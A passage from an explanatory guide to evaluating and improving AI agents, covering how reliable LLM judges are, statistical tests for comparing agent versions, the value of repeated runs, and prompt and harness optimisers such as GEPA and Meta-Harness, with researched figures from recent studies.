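Using the same error rates for both models moved the estimates further from the truth, and more than doubled the error with Mistral Large as judge. Using separate rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were more than 95 points wide. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels for each model's answers and refines the estimate with the judge's scores on the remaining answers, giving a poor judge less weight. Its estimate put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

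No method worked well in biology because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J with confidence intervals for each model, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models. Even good values don't guarantee a fair comparison. In maths, the judges were better and their J values for the two models were closer, but they still put Gemma about four points behind when the models were practically level.

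Crayton found a milder case when comparing prompts. The scorer's F1, a combined measure of false and missed flags for which 1 is perfect, was 0.916 overall. But the share of sound responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of this variation. Crayton then used 300 matched cases to compare a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral one. The confident prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points when measured with the scorer, but by 2.3 points, and possibly not at all, when measured with the reference labels. In two other comparisons, both measures showed a change in the same direction. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the study can't establish which measure was right.

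A judge's scores can remain a reliable guide after some changes to an agent but not others. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used one version of a chatbot to learn how a judge's scores translated into reference scores, then tested the same translation on other versions, using a small sample of reference scores for each. The average error was still about zero for a near-copy of the original, a version on a larger model and one with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful version, the translated scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so this too was a comparison between models. None of the versions came from a search for higher judge scores, which is more likely to produce answers that the judge overrates.

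An automatic search may try dozens of candidates, and labelling answers from all of them would cost too much. A reasonable compromise is to label answers from only the incumbent and the candidate the search selects, before deciding whether to release that candidate.

### Choosing between answers to the same query

A judge can track the general quality of answers and still be bad at picking the better of two. The table shows a made-up example in which two versions of an agent each answer an easy query and a hard one, and people and a judge score every answer from 0 to 1.

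| | People: version A | People: version B | Judge: version A | Judge: version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy query | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard query | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Across the four answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's because the judge, like people, scores both versions higher on the easy query. But on each query, it gives the higher score to the version that people rated lower. A developer choosing between versions gives both the same queries, so query difficulty affects both equally, and the judge needs to tell which of two answers to the same query is better.

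In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from the same setup, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the answer with the highest score won, with ties broken at random.

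| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation with the reference scores across all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within a prompt | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to the same prompt that got equal scores | 67% |
| Prompts for which the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.0% |

Landesberg calculated the correlation within a prompt by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, which removes the effect of difficulty. The judge captured about a fifth of the possible gain in quality from always picking the best answer instead of picking at random. It picked the best answer only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

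Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and made the overall correlation look fairly high. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it often gave two answers the same score. It understated the differences it did detect. On average, a ten-point gap between the reference scores of two answers to the same prompt corresponded to a gap of less than two points in the judge's scores.

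Landesberg accepts that the overall correlation may be good enough for comparing whole systems across many prompts. A judge with a weak but unbiased preference for better answers will usually rank two systems correctly if it sees enough answers, because its random errors average out. But a high overall correlation can't show that the preference is unbiased, as the example with versions A and B illustrates. An optimiser that compares similar versions on a few dozen queries also has few answers over which to average out errors. The within-query correlation, measured on answers from both versions, is therefore the one to check.

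Comparing answers directly can recover some of the information lost by scoring them separately. Landesberg gave the same GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better.

| 7,000 pairs of answers | Scored separately | Compared directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

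Some pairs of answers had different reference scores but tied when the judge scored each answer separately. When the judge compared these answers directly, it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its separate scores didn't show. The 61.2% figure is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to reject.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, in which the judge compared every pair. GPT-5 captured 68.6% of the possible gain by comparing pairs and 79.8% by scoring each answer separately, and the comparisons used about twice as much text. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, but they are a good reason to try both methods on labelled answers before choosing one.

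The result also depends heavily on the judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 18.6%. For all five judges tested, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt one.

The choice of answers can also inflate a judge's results. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at separating similar answers. A developer whose candidates differ by a few lines of instructions should test the judge on answers about as similar as theirs.

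Landesberg's reference scores came with the data. They apparently originate from the study with Narayan, in which GPT-5 supplied them. If so, the 21% measures how well one set of model scores predicts another, and the figure for predicting human preferences could be higher or lower.

### Improving the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric to improve its scoring. The judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After each round, it scored the same 54 code directories, and Wahi counted how often its score exactly matched the reference.

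| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Average error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
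| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting brought no improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its rationale before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A language model generates text in sequence, so a judge that gives its score first can only use its rationale to justify that score.

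The improvement is smaller when measured from the original rubric, which matched 25 directories, compared with 28 in the final round. Wahi ran each round once and used models from a single family, so a difference of three directories is weak evidence. Landesberg found the opposite in a test on 300 prompts, where telling the judge to think step by step before scoring reduced its accuracy from 39% to 35%. Writing the rationale first is easy to try, but the developer should use labelled answers to check whether it helps.

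The reference scores in Wahi's study are a further weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. Most of the test therefore measured how closely the judge matched another model. Wahi acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was no benchmark.

Wahi also reports that the judge reached 80% exact agreement on a subset of 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54 with the same instructions. The 80% was a poor guide to how the judge would do on new code. If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop is probably overfitting, since the instructions had been adjusted to suit those 15. Part may come from the change of labeller, if the 15 are the ones the engineers scored.

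Granqvist and colleagues had more success with a different method. They gave an optimiser 20 of the answers their experts had labelled, and it added examples from them to the judge's prompt. They then tested the judge on the other ten. The judge got 1 point for matching the experts' majority vote, 0.5 for a label one step away, and 0 for a label two steps away. Its average rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

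With four metrics per answer, that average covers 40 scores, and the gain equals moving five of them one step closer to the experts' scores. The ten answers may also have been unusually difficult. Across all 30, the unoptimised judge had differed from the experts by one step on only 16 of 120 scores, an average of about 0.93.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Wahi mostly added rules to the rubric while Granqvist and colleagues added examples. Huynh and colleagues also found that examples tended to bring judges closer to human scores. Both studies are too small to show which method is better, since one used 54 directories and the other ten test answers. A developer who tunes a judge should keep some human-labelled answers out of the tuning, use them to measure the judge's final agreement with people, and collect new labels before tuning it again.

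## Telling a real difference from noise

Two versions of an agent will usually get different scores even if neither is better. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054, mostly because it was 0.3 ahead on a single task. Jarmak then ran both configurations three times on the same five tasks. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the difference on that single task disappeared.

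The methods below compare one candidate with one incumbent. Picking the best of many candidates needs stricter tests, because the winner's score is partly luck.

### Where the noise comes from

A score depends on which queries the developer chose, how the agent happened to behave on them, and how the judge happened to score the answers.

Running the same queries again shows how much an agent's behaviour varies, but not how much a different set of queries would have changed the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six coding agents on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They ran each agent ten times at its normal *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and ten times at temperature 0. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

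Temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They went on to search different parts of the code, and only one solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at 0. Developers should therefore test an agent at the temperature its users will get.

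The judge adds its own noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 45% of the variation in single scores came from repeated scoring of the same item. These errors largely average out over a whole test set. When Ma and colleagues had their judge score the same phone-task trajectories three times, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of less than one point.

Adding queries doesn't average out a judge's consistent preferences. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated scorings by one judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, explains that if one judge scores a version higher than other judges do, that preference affects every query, so only more judges can dilute it. The problem almost vanished when Anand's judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them separately. But an answer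 won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so a pairwise judge should see each pair in both orders.

Anand also found that 99.8% of the repeated judgements were initially copies of saved responses, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Developers need to turn off response caching before measuring noise.

### The paired comparison

Suppose a developer runs both versions once on the same 20 queries. Five queries go from fail to pass, two go from pass to fail, and 13 don't change. The number of passes rises by three, which raises the pass rate by 15 percentage points.

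The 13 unchanged queries don't favour either version, so the evidence comes from the other seven. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Of the 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, 58 split 5 to 2 or more unevenly. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is therefore 58/128, or about 0.45. This is the *p-value* of an exact two-sided *McNemar's test*. By convention, people treat a difference as real if p is below 0.05.

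With ten times as many queries and the same proportions, 50 queries improve and 20 get worse. The gain is still 15 points, but p is now below 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, which was roughly −10 to +40 points, narrows to between +7 and +23.

Two comparisons show how the result depends on the changed queries. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) compared two ways of showing an agent how to do a task, and *GameEngineBench* (2026) compared coding agents.

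| Comparison | Queries | Improved | Got worse | Gain in points | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small example | 20 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Large example | 200 | 50 | 20 | 15 | below 0.001 |
| *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* | 43 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0.031 |
| *GameEngineBench*, gain of Claude Fable 5 (max) over GPT-5.5 (high) | 110 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 0.024 |
| *GameEngineBench*, two settings of GPT-5.5 | 110 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.000 |

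A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six changes, and if there are exactly six, all of them must go the same way. The result for Claude Fable 5 would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the benchmark includes 55 comparisons and, after correcting for that number, counts this one as a tie.

For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, the developer subtracts the current version's score from the candidate's on each query and averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of queries, and the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores query by query because subtraction removes the effect of query difficulty that both versions share.

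A comparison is properly paired only if both versions face the same conditions. Jarmak abandoned a planned pairing after a review found that one configuration would receive an altered copy of the code. The conditions also include computing resources. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one benchmark differed by six points between the best- and worst-resourced setups.

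A perfect score is also uncertain. An agent that fails 14% of the time will pass 20 queries in a row about 5% of the time, so 20 passes out of 20 show, with 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 14%. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 passes in a row.

### How many queries a comparison needs

A high p-value doesn't show that two versions are equally good, because the test may have been too small to find a difference. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the candidate truly improves 25% of queries and worsens 10%, a test on 20 queries will find the difference significant only about one time in ten.

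Miller gives a formula for planning a larger test. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is approximately:

queries = 7.85 × variance of the differences / gain²

For pass-or-fail results, the variance is the share of queries that change minus the square of the gain. In the example, that is 0.35 − 0.15² = 0.3275, so the developer needs 7.85 × 0.3275 / 0.0225, or about 115 queries. Smaller gains need far more:

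| True gain | If 35% of queries change | If 20% of queries change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points | 115 | 60 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 620 |
| 2 points | 6,900 | 3,900 |

These figures assume that each query is run once and that the queries are unrelated. The share of tasks needed to compare agents varies by benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that 15% of the tasks in AppWorld could stand in for the full set, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

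### Repeated runs or more queries

Few developers have 1,100 queries, but they can run the ones they have several times. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this helps.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of the full set of 500 tasks each version needs. Across their tests, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, their formula is:

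runs per version = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gain)²

Detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each version. Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs, which is 18,000 attempts per version.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from repeated runs in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They had 16 models attempt each of 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out.

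The results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The uncertainty in a score has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between queries + variance between runs / number of runs) / number of queries

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate how well an agent does on those particular 500 tasks, so the variance between queries doesn't count as uncertainty, and the developer can make the remaining error as small as they like by adding runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind. For that estimate the variance between queries does count, and running the same queries again doesn't reduce it, so extra runs soon stop helping.

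In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% after five runs on 99 problems. The confidence interval was about 4 points wide for those problems but 18 points wide for new ones. A developer can therefore use repeated runs to find out which version is better on a fixed set of queries, but needs more queries to show that the result will hold for others. Developers usually want to know whether it will, since users bring new queries.

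However, the 23% limit may be too pessimistic for agents. Zhou and colleagues tested models that wrote code in one step, at a fairly low temperature. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools. By the formula above, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 12% to 45%. The highest figure comes from GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, of which it solved 6.6%.

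The limit also applies to a single score rather than a paired comparison. Similar versions tend to find the same queries hard, so pairing removes much of the variance between queries and leaves mostly run-to-run variation, which repetition can reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | Smallest significant difference between two typical models |
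| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

The benefit may be even larger when two versions of an agent differ by a few lines of instructions, though Wang studied models rather than edits to instructions.

If new queries are available at no extra cost, adding them is still better than using the same number of runs to repeat existing ones. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using those 1,980 runs on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2.

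But good queries usually cost money, because someone has to write and check the reference answers. Zhou and colleagues calculate that on their benchmark, repeating existing problems becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. A query that needs an hour of an expert's time will often cost more than that.

Even many runs on a single task may not distinguish two agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs than between the six combinations' averages. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences between the agents would take 39 to 113 runs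 of each.

### Related queries

Related queries provide less information than independent ones, so the tests above can overstate the evidence. Suppose the 200 queries in the large example come from 40 documents, five from each, and the queries for a document always change together. The 50 improvements then come from ten documents and the 20 failures from four. A split of 10 to 4 gives p = 0.18, whereas counting every query separately gave p < 0.001.

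Real queries are usually less closely related than this, but the effect can still be large. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simplest solution is to average the differences within each document and treat each document as one observation. A *clustered standard error* makes a similar correction when documents have different numbers of queries.

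Repeated runs of the same query are related, so ten runs of each of 20 queries don't give 200 independent results. The developer should average the runs for each query before comparing versions. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs as if they were independent, their confidence intervals for new problems were about half as wide as they should have been.

### Success at least once or every time

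Repeated runs can also show how consistent an agent is. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. Bjarnason and colleagues report both for five attempts:

| Agent (model and harness) | Average success | At least once in five | All five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
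| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs on a query, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With six successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The developer then averages each figure over the queries.

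Success in at least one of several attempts is the right measure if something, such as a test suite for code, can reliably pick out the successful attempt. Consistency matters more when a customer asks about a refund, because the customer gets one answer. A new version can have a higher average and still be less consistent. Suppose the current version always passes one of two queries and always fails the other. Its average is 50%, and so is its pass^5, the chance of passing a query on all five attempts, averaged across queries. A candidate that passes each query 60% of the time has a higher average, but its pass^5 is 8%.

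*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to consistency by counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all *k* runs. The developer should choose *k* before the test, because a larger *k* makes any inconsistent agent look worse.

### Fixing the numbers before the test

1. **Choose the smallest gain that would justify releasing the candidate.** Decide also whether to measure average success or success every time.
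2. **Run a pilot on the development set.** Run the incumbent and an earlier version two or three times each to estimate how many queries change and how much the results vary between runs. To save money, repeat only some queries. The design in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) runs all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time.
3. **Calculate the number of queries.** Use Miller's formula, allow for related queries and add a margin, because a small pilot gives only a rough estimate.
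4. **If there aren't enough queries, add runs.** If the test still couldn't detect the chosen gain, collect more queries or accept that it can only find larger gains.
5. **Write down the queries, the number of runs, the test and the decision rule.** Don't keep adding runs until p falls below 0.05, since this makes a false alarm more likely.
6. **Run both versions under the same conditions.** Use the same tools, time limits, computing resources and judge, and alternate between the versions so that a change in an outside service affects both.
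7. **Allow "inconclusive" as a result.** *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for detecting when a new version is worse, passes a version only if the test had enough power to find a decline. If the test was too small, the developer can keep the incumbent, but shouldn't report that the two versions are equally good.

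## Turning scores into changes to the agent

A low score shows that an agent has a problem, but not what to change. Fixing the problem requires reading the trajectories of the failed runs, working out the causes, and editing the agent's instructions, tools or code. A developer can do this by hand or leave it to an optimiser.

### Fixing an agent by hand

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe the manual method:

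1. Collect a varied set of about 100 trajectories, from real users if possible.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read them and write a note on each failure. It's usually best to note the first thing that went wrong, because one early mistake can cause several later ones.
3. Group the notes into categories and count the failures in each.
4. Keep reading until new trajectories stop revealing new kinds of failure.

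A language model can help group the notes and find more examples, but Husain and Shankar recommend first annotating at least 30 trajectories by hand. Husain (2026) adds in *Automating Error Analysis* that writing a rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake. A developer who wrote the metrics in advance should therefore check whether they cover every category of failure that turns up.

The counts show which repairs could help most. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, sorted the weak citations in a research agent's reports by the reason the judge gave:

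| Reason | Weak citations |
| --- | --- |
| The source doesn't support the specific claim | 173 |
| The source is on the right topic but lacks the exact fact | 165 |
| One citation covers several claims | 36 |
| A number or date is wrong | 6 |
| The link doesn't work or leads outside the permitted sources | 4 |

Repairing the links would fix at most 4 of these 384 citations, while making the agent check each page for the exact claim could help with almost 90%. But the two largest categories overlap, and neither gives the cause. Someone who read the trajectories could tell whether the agent never opened a page or misread it. These two problems probably need different fixes.

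The developer then makes one change and runs the same queries again. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) shows why it should be only one. A coding agent that was improving another agent on 89 tasks in a computer terminal found a bug behind 11 of that agent's 41 crashes. In one search it fixed the bug, but its other edits broke as many tasks as the search had gained, so the number of tasks passed stayed at 27. Testing the edits separately would have let the researchers keep the repair and drop the rest, but it would have cost more, since each run of all 89 tasks costs about $180.

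### GEPA: rewriting the prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present an optimiser that changes only an agent's prompts. It needs a development set and a selection set, and the search has seven steps:

1. Score the starting agent on every query in the selection set.
2. Pick one of the candidates found so far. At first, the starting agent is the only one.
3. Pick one of the candidate's prompts, and run the candidate on a few queries from the development set.
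4. Give a language model the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and written feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed rubric items. The model works out what in the prompt led to the failures and rewrites it.
5. Run the new candidate on the same few queries, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
6. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

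Many simpler optimisers always build on the candidate with the best average. In step 2, GEPA instead finds the best candidate for each query and picks among these at random, favouring those that lead on more queries. In this made-up example, three candidates have scores on four queries:

| Candidate | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
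| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

GEPA picks A three-quarters of the time and B a quarter. It never picks C, which has a higher average than B but isn't the best on any query. B may contain an instruction that solves query 4, and a search that built only on A might never find that instruction.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two rules on four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always building on the best candidate raised it by 6.1. Across all six of their tasks, GEPA raised the average test score by 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen gained 20 points on questions that require several documents but less than 2 on following instructions. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, raised Qwen's score by 3.7 points with 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA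 used about 3,900 on average.

GEPA's prompts are often much longer than the originals. One starting prompt only told a question-answering system to produce a search query from the question and a summary of what it had already found. GEPA's version adds that the query should look for the missing information instead of rephrasing the question, and gives examples, such as searching for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" when the summary covers only one parish. The general advice should help with new questions, but an example this specific probably came from a development query, and an optimiser that collects many of them may be storing answers.

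### Meta-Harness: rewriting the code

Better prompts can't fix a broken tool. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the harness itself. The coding agent, Claude Code in the paper's tests, has access to a folder for each earlier version, containing that version's code, scores and full trajectories. It searches these files for the causes of failures and writes a new version. The system tests the new version and saves the results in another folder. A typical search tests about 60 versions over 20 rounds.

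One test can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can read at once. To find out whether the coding agent needed the full trajectories, Lee and colleagues ran the search with less information on a set of text classification tasks:

| What the coding agent could read | Median accuracy of its versions | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
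| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries didn't help, perhaps because they left out the details needed to trace a failure to a line of code. These accuracies come from the queries used in the search. On separate test queries, the chosen version scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same 89 terminal tasks that *VeRO* used, the new harness passed 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the better of the two human-designed harnesses it started from. This is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the final score. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that wouldn't catch a general change that happens to suit these 89.

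During this search, the coding agent had trouble when it changed several things at once. Two early versions combined code repairs with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent identified the prompt as the likely cause and separated it from the repairs. It eventually tried a safer addition, which produced the best version in the search.

Ursekar and colleagues compared editing only an agent's prompts and settings with editing its code as well. Over five benchmarks, the starting agents averaged 0.50. GEPA raised this to 0.54, as did a coding agent that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings. The same coding agent raised it to 0.61 when it could edit everything. Most of the improvement came on tasks that need tools, with little or none on maths and science questions. Even with full access, the coding agents tended to go back to editing prompts when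 more ambitious changes failed.

### Rejecting changes that break solved tasks

GEPA and Meta-Harness can both return a version that fails tasks the old one solved, as long as it improves enough on other tasks. Some newer optimisers try to prevent this. For example, RELAI-VCL, a commercial optimiser, rejects any candidate that improves on new tasks but gets worse at old ones.

Others apply the idea less strictly. *Self-Harness* (2026) tests each edit on the tasks that prompted it and on other tasks that the model proposing the edit has never seen. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) lets changes accumulate, but regularly tests the agent on a separate set of tasks and restores the last accepted version if the success rate has fallen. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), the optimiser looks for the lines of an edit that caused a failure and removes only those. *TransHarness* (2026) gets feedback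 on each edit from tasks other than the one that prompted it, so a repair that works only for that task gets no credit. The extra tasks belong to the selection set, though some of these papers call them "held-out", because their scores are used to decide which edits to keep.

A strict rule also rejects good edits by chance. Suppose an agent has solved 20 tasks and would pass each of them again 95% of the time. After an edit with no effect, the agent would still fail at least one of the 20 in 64% of tests. The optimiser therefore has to run each task several times or allow for some random failures.

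### A research agent tested on new topics

Lumer and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests of whether an optimiser's gains carry over to new queries. They used GEPA on the research agent whose citations appear in the table above. One part of this agent plans and writes the report, and another searches a fixed collection of news articles. Both run on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote their prompts.

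A report with the wrong answer scored 0. One with the right answer scored up to 1, depending on whether its cited links existed in the collection, whether the sources were about the claims, whether they supported the claims, and whether the citations were numbered correctly.

The optimiser had 24 training tasks, which served as the development set, and 24 validation tasks, which served as the selection set. Another 500 tasks on 254 topics formed the held-out set, and no topic appeared in more than one set. With a budget of 240 runs, GEPA produced six new versions:

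| Version | Built from | Words in both prompts | Share that was memorised answers | Validation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | – | 1,069 | 0% | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,754 | 24% | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1 | 2,535 | 40% | 0.795 |
| 3 | 2 | 3,068 | 40% | 0.867 |
| **4 (winner)** | 2 | 3,611 | 48% | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4 | 4,039 | 59% | 0.805 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,336 | 50% | 0.840 |

Version 4 gained 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on the held-out tasks, where its score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain was 0.051 to 0.107. Version 4 did better than the starting agent on 287 of the 500 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66.

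Nearly half of the winning prompt was training questions copied with their answers and source links. To test whether these helped, Lumer and colleagues ran the old and new prompts on the 24 training questions. The new prompt gained 0.090, about as much as on unfamiliar topics, so the copied answers didn't help. The agent already answered about 92% of these questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, and several of the copied answers didn't match the reference answers. Copied answers could be more useful to an agent that gets most questions wrong. Lumer and colleagues also expect more memorisation in narrow fields where the same facts keep coming up.

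Memorisation therefore doesn't explain why the validation gain was so much larger than the held-out one. It was never a likely explanation, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the copied answers. Lumer and colleagues think that GEPA picked a version that got lucky on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. They didn't test this directly, for instance by adding validation tasks, but repeating the search with different random seeds gave some support:

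| Search | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main search | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second search | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third search | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The difference varied from search to search, as it would if luck caused it. All three held-out gains were statistically significant, averaging 0.107, so the improvement was real. But a developer who saw only the validation scores would have overestimated it by 30% to 160%.

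The optimised agent improved on three of the four citation measures. On 200 of the held-out tasks, its average score for whether sources support the claims rose from 0.53 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this was still its weakest point. But because it gave the answer first, it sometimes committed to a wrong answer where the old version had hedged. On the same 200 tasks, 12 answers went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. In a small test, the new version also used about 32% more tokens per query.

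All of these scores come from OpenAI judges assessing an OpenAI agent. One of the researchers labelled by hand whether the source supported the claim in a sample of citations, and the judge gave the same label for 80% of them. On 12 tasks, the gain was larger with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge (0.129 against 0.069). These checks are too small to rule out bias, but they don't suggest that the OpenAI judges created the gain.

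### Could a person have written the winning prompt?

Apart from the copied answers, the winning prompt mostly contained a few rules that would apply to any topic:

- Put the answer at the start of the report.
- Give each claim its own citation.
- Check that the cited page supports the specific claim.
- Cite only pages in the collection.
- Number the citations in order.

Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised answers from the prompt and tested the rest on 100 held-out tasks to estimate what a person could have achieved by hand. This "hand-written" version gained 0.047, or about 57% of the full prompt's 0.083 gain on the same tasks. The 57% is a rough estimate because, with only 100 tasks, the confidence intervals for both the 0.047 and the remaining 0.036 include zero.

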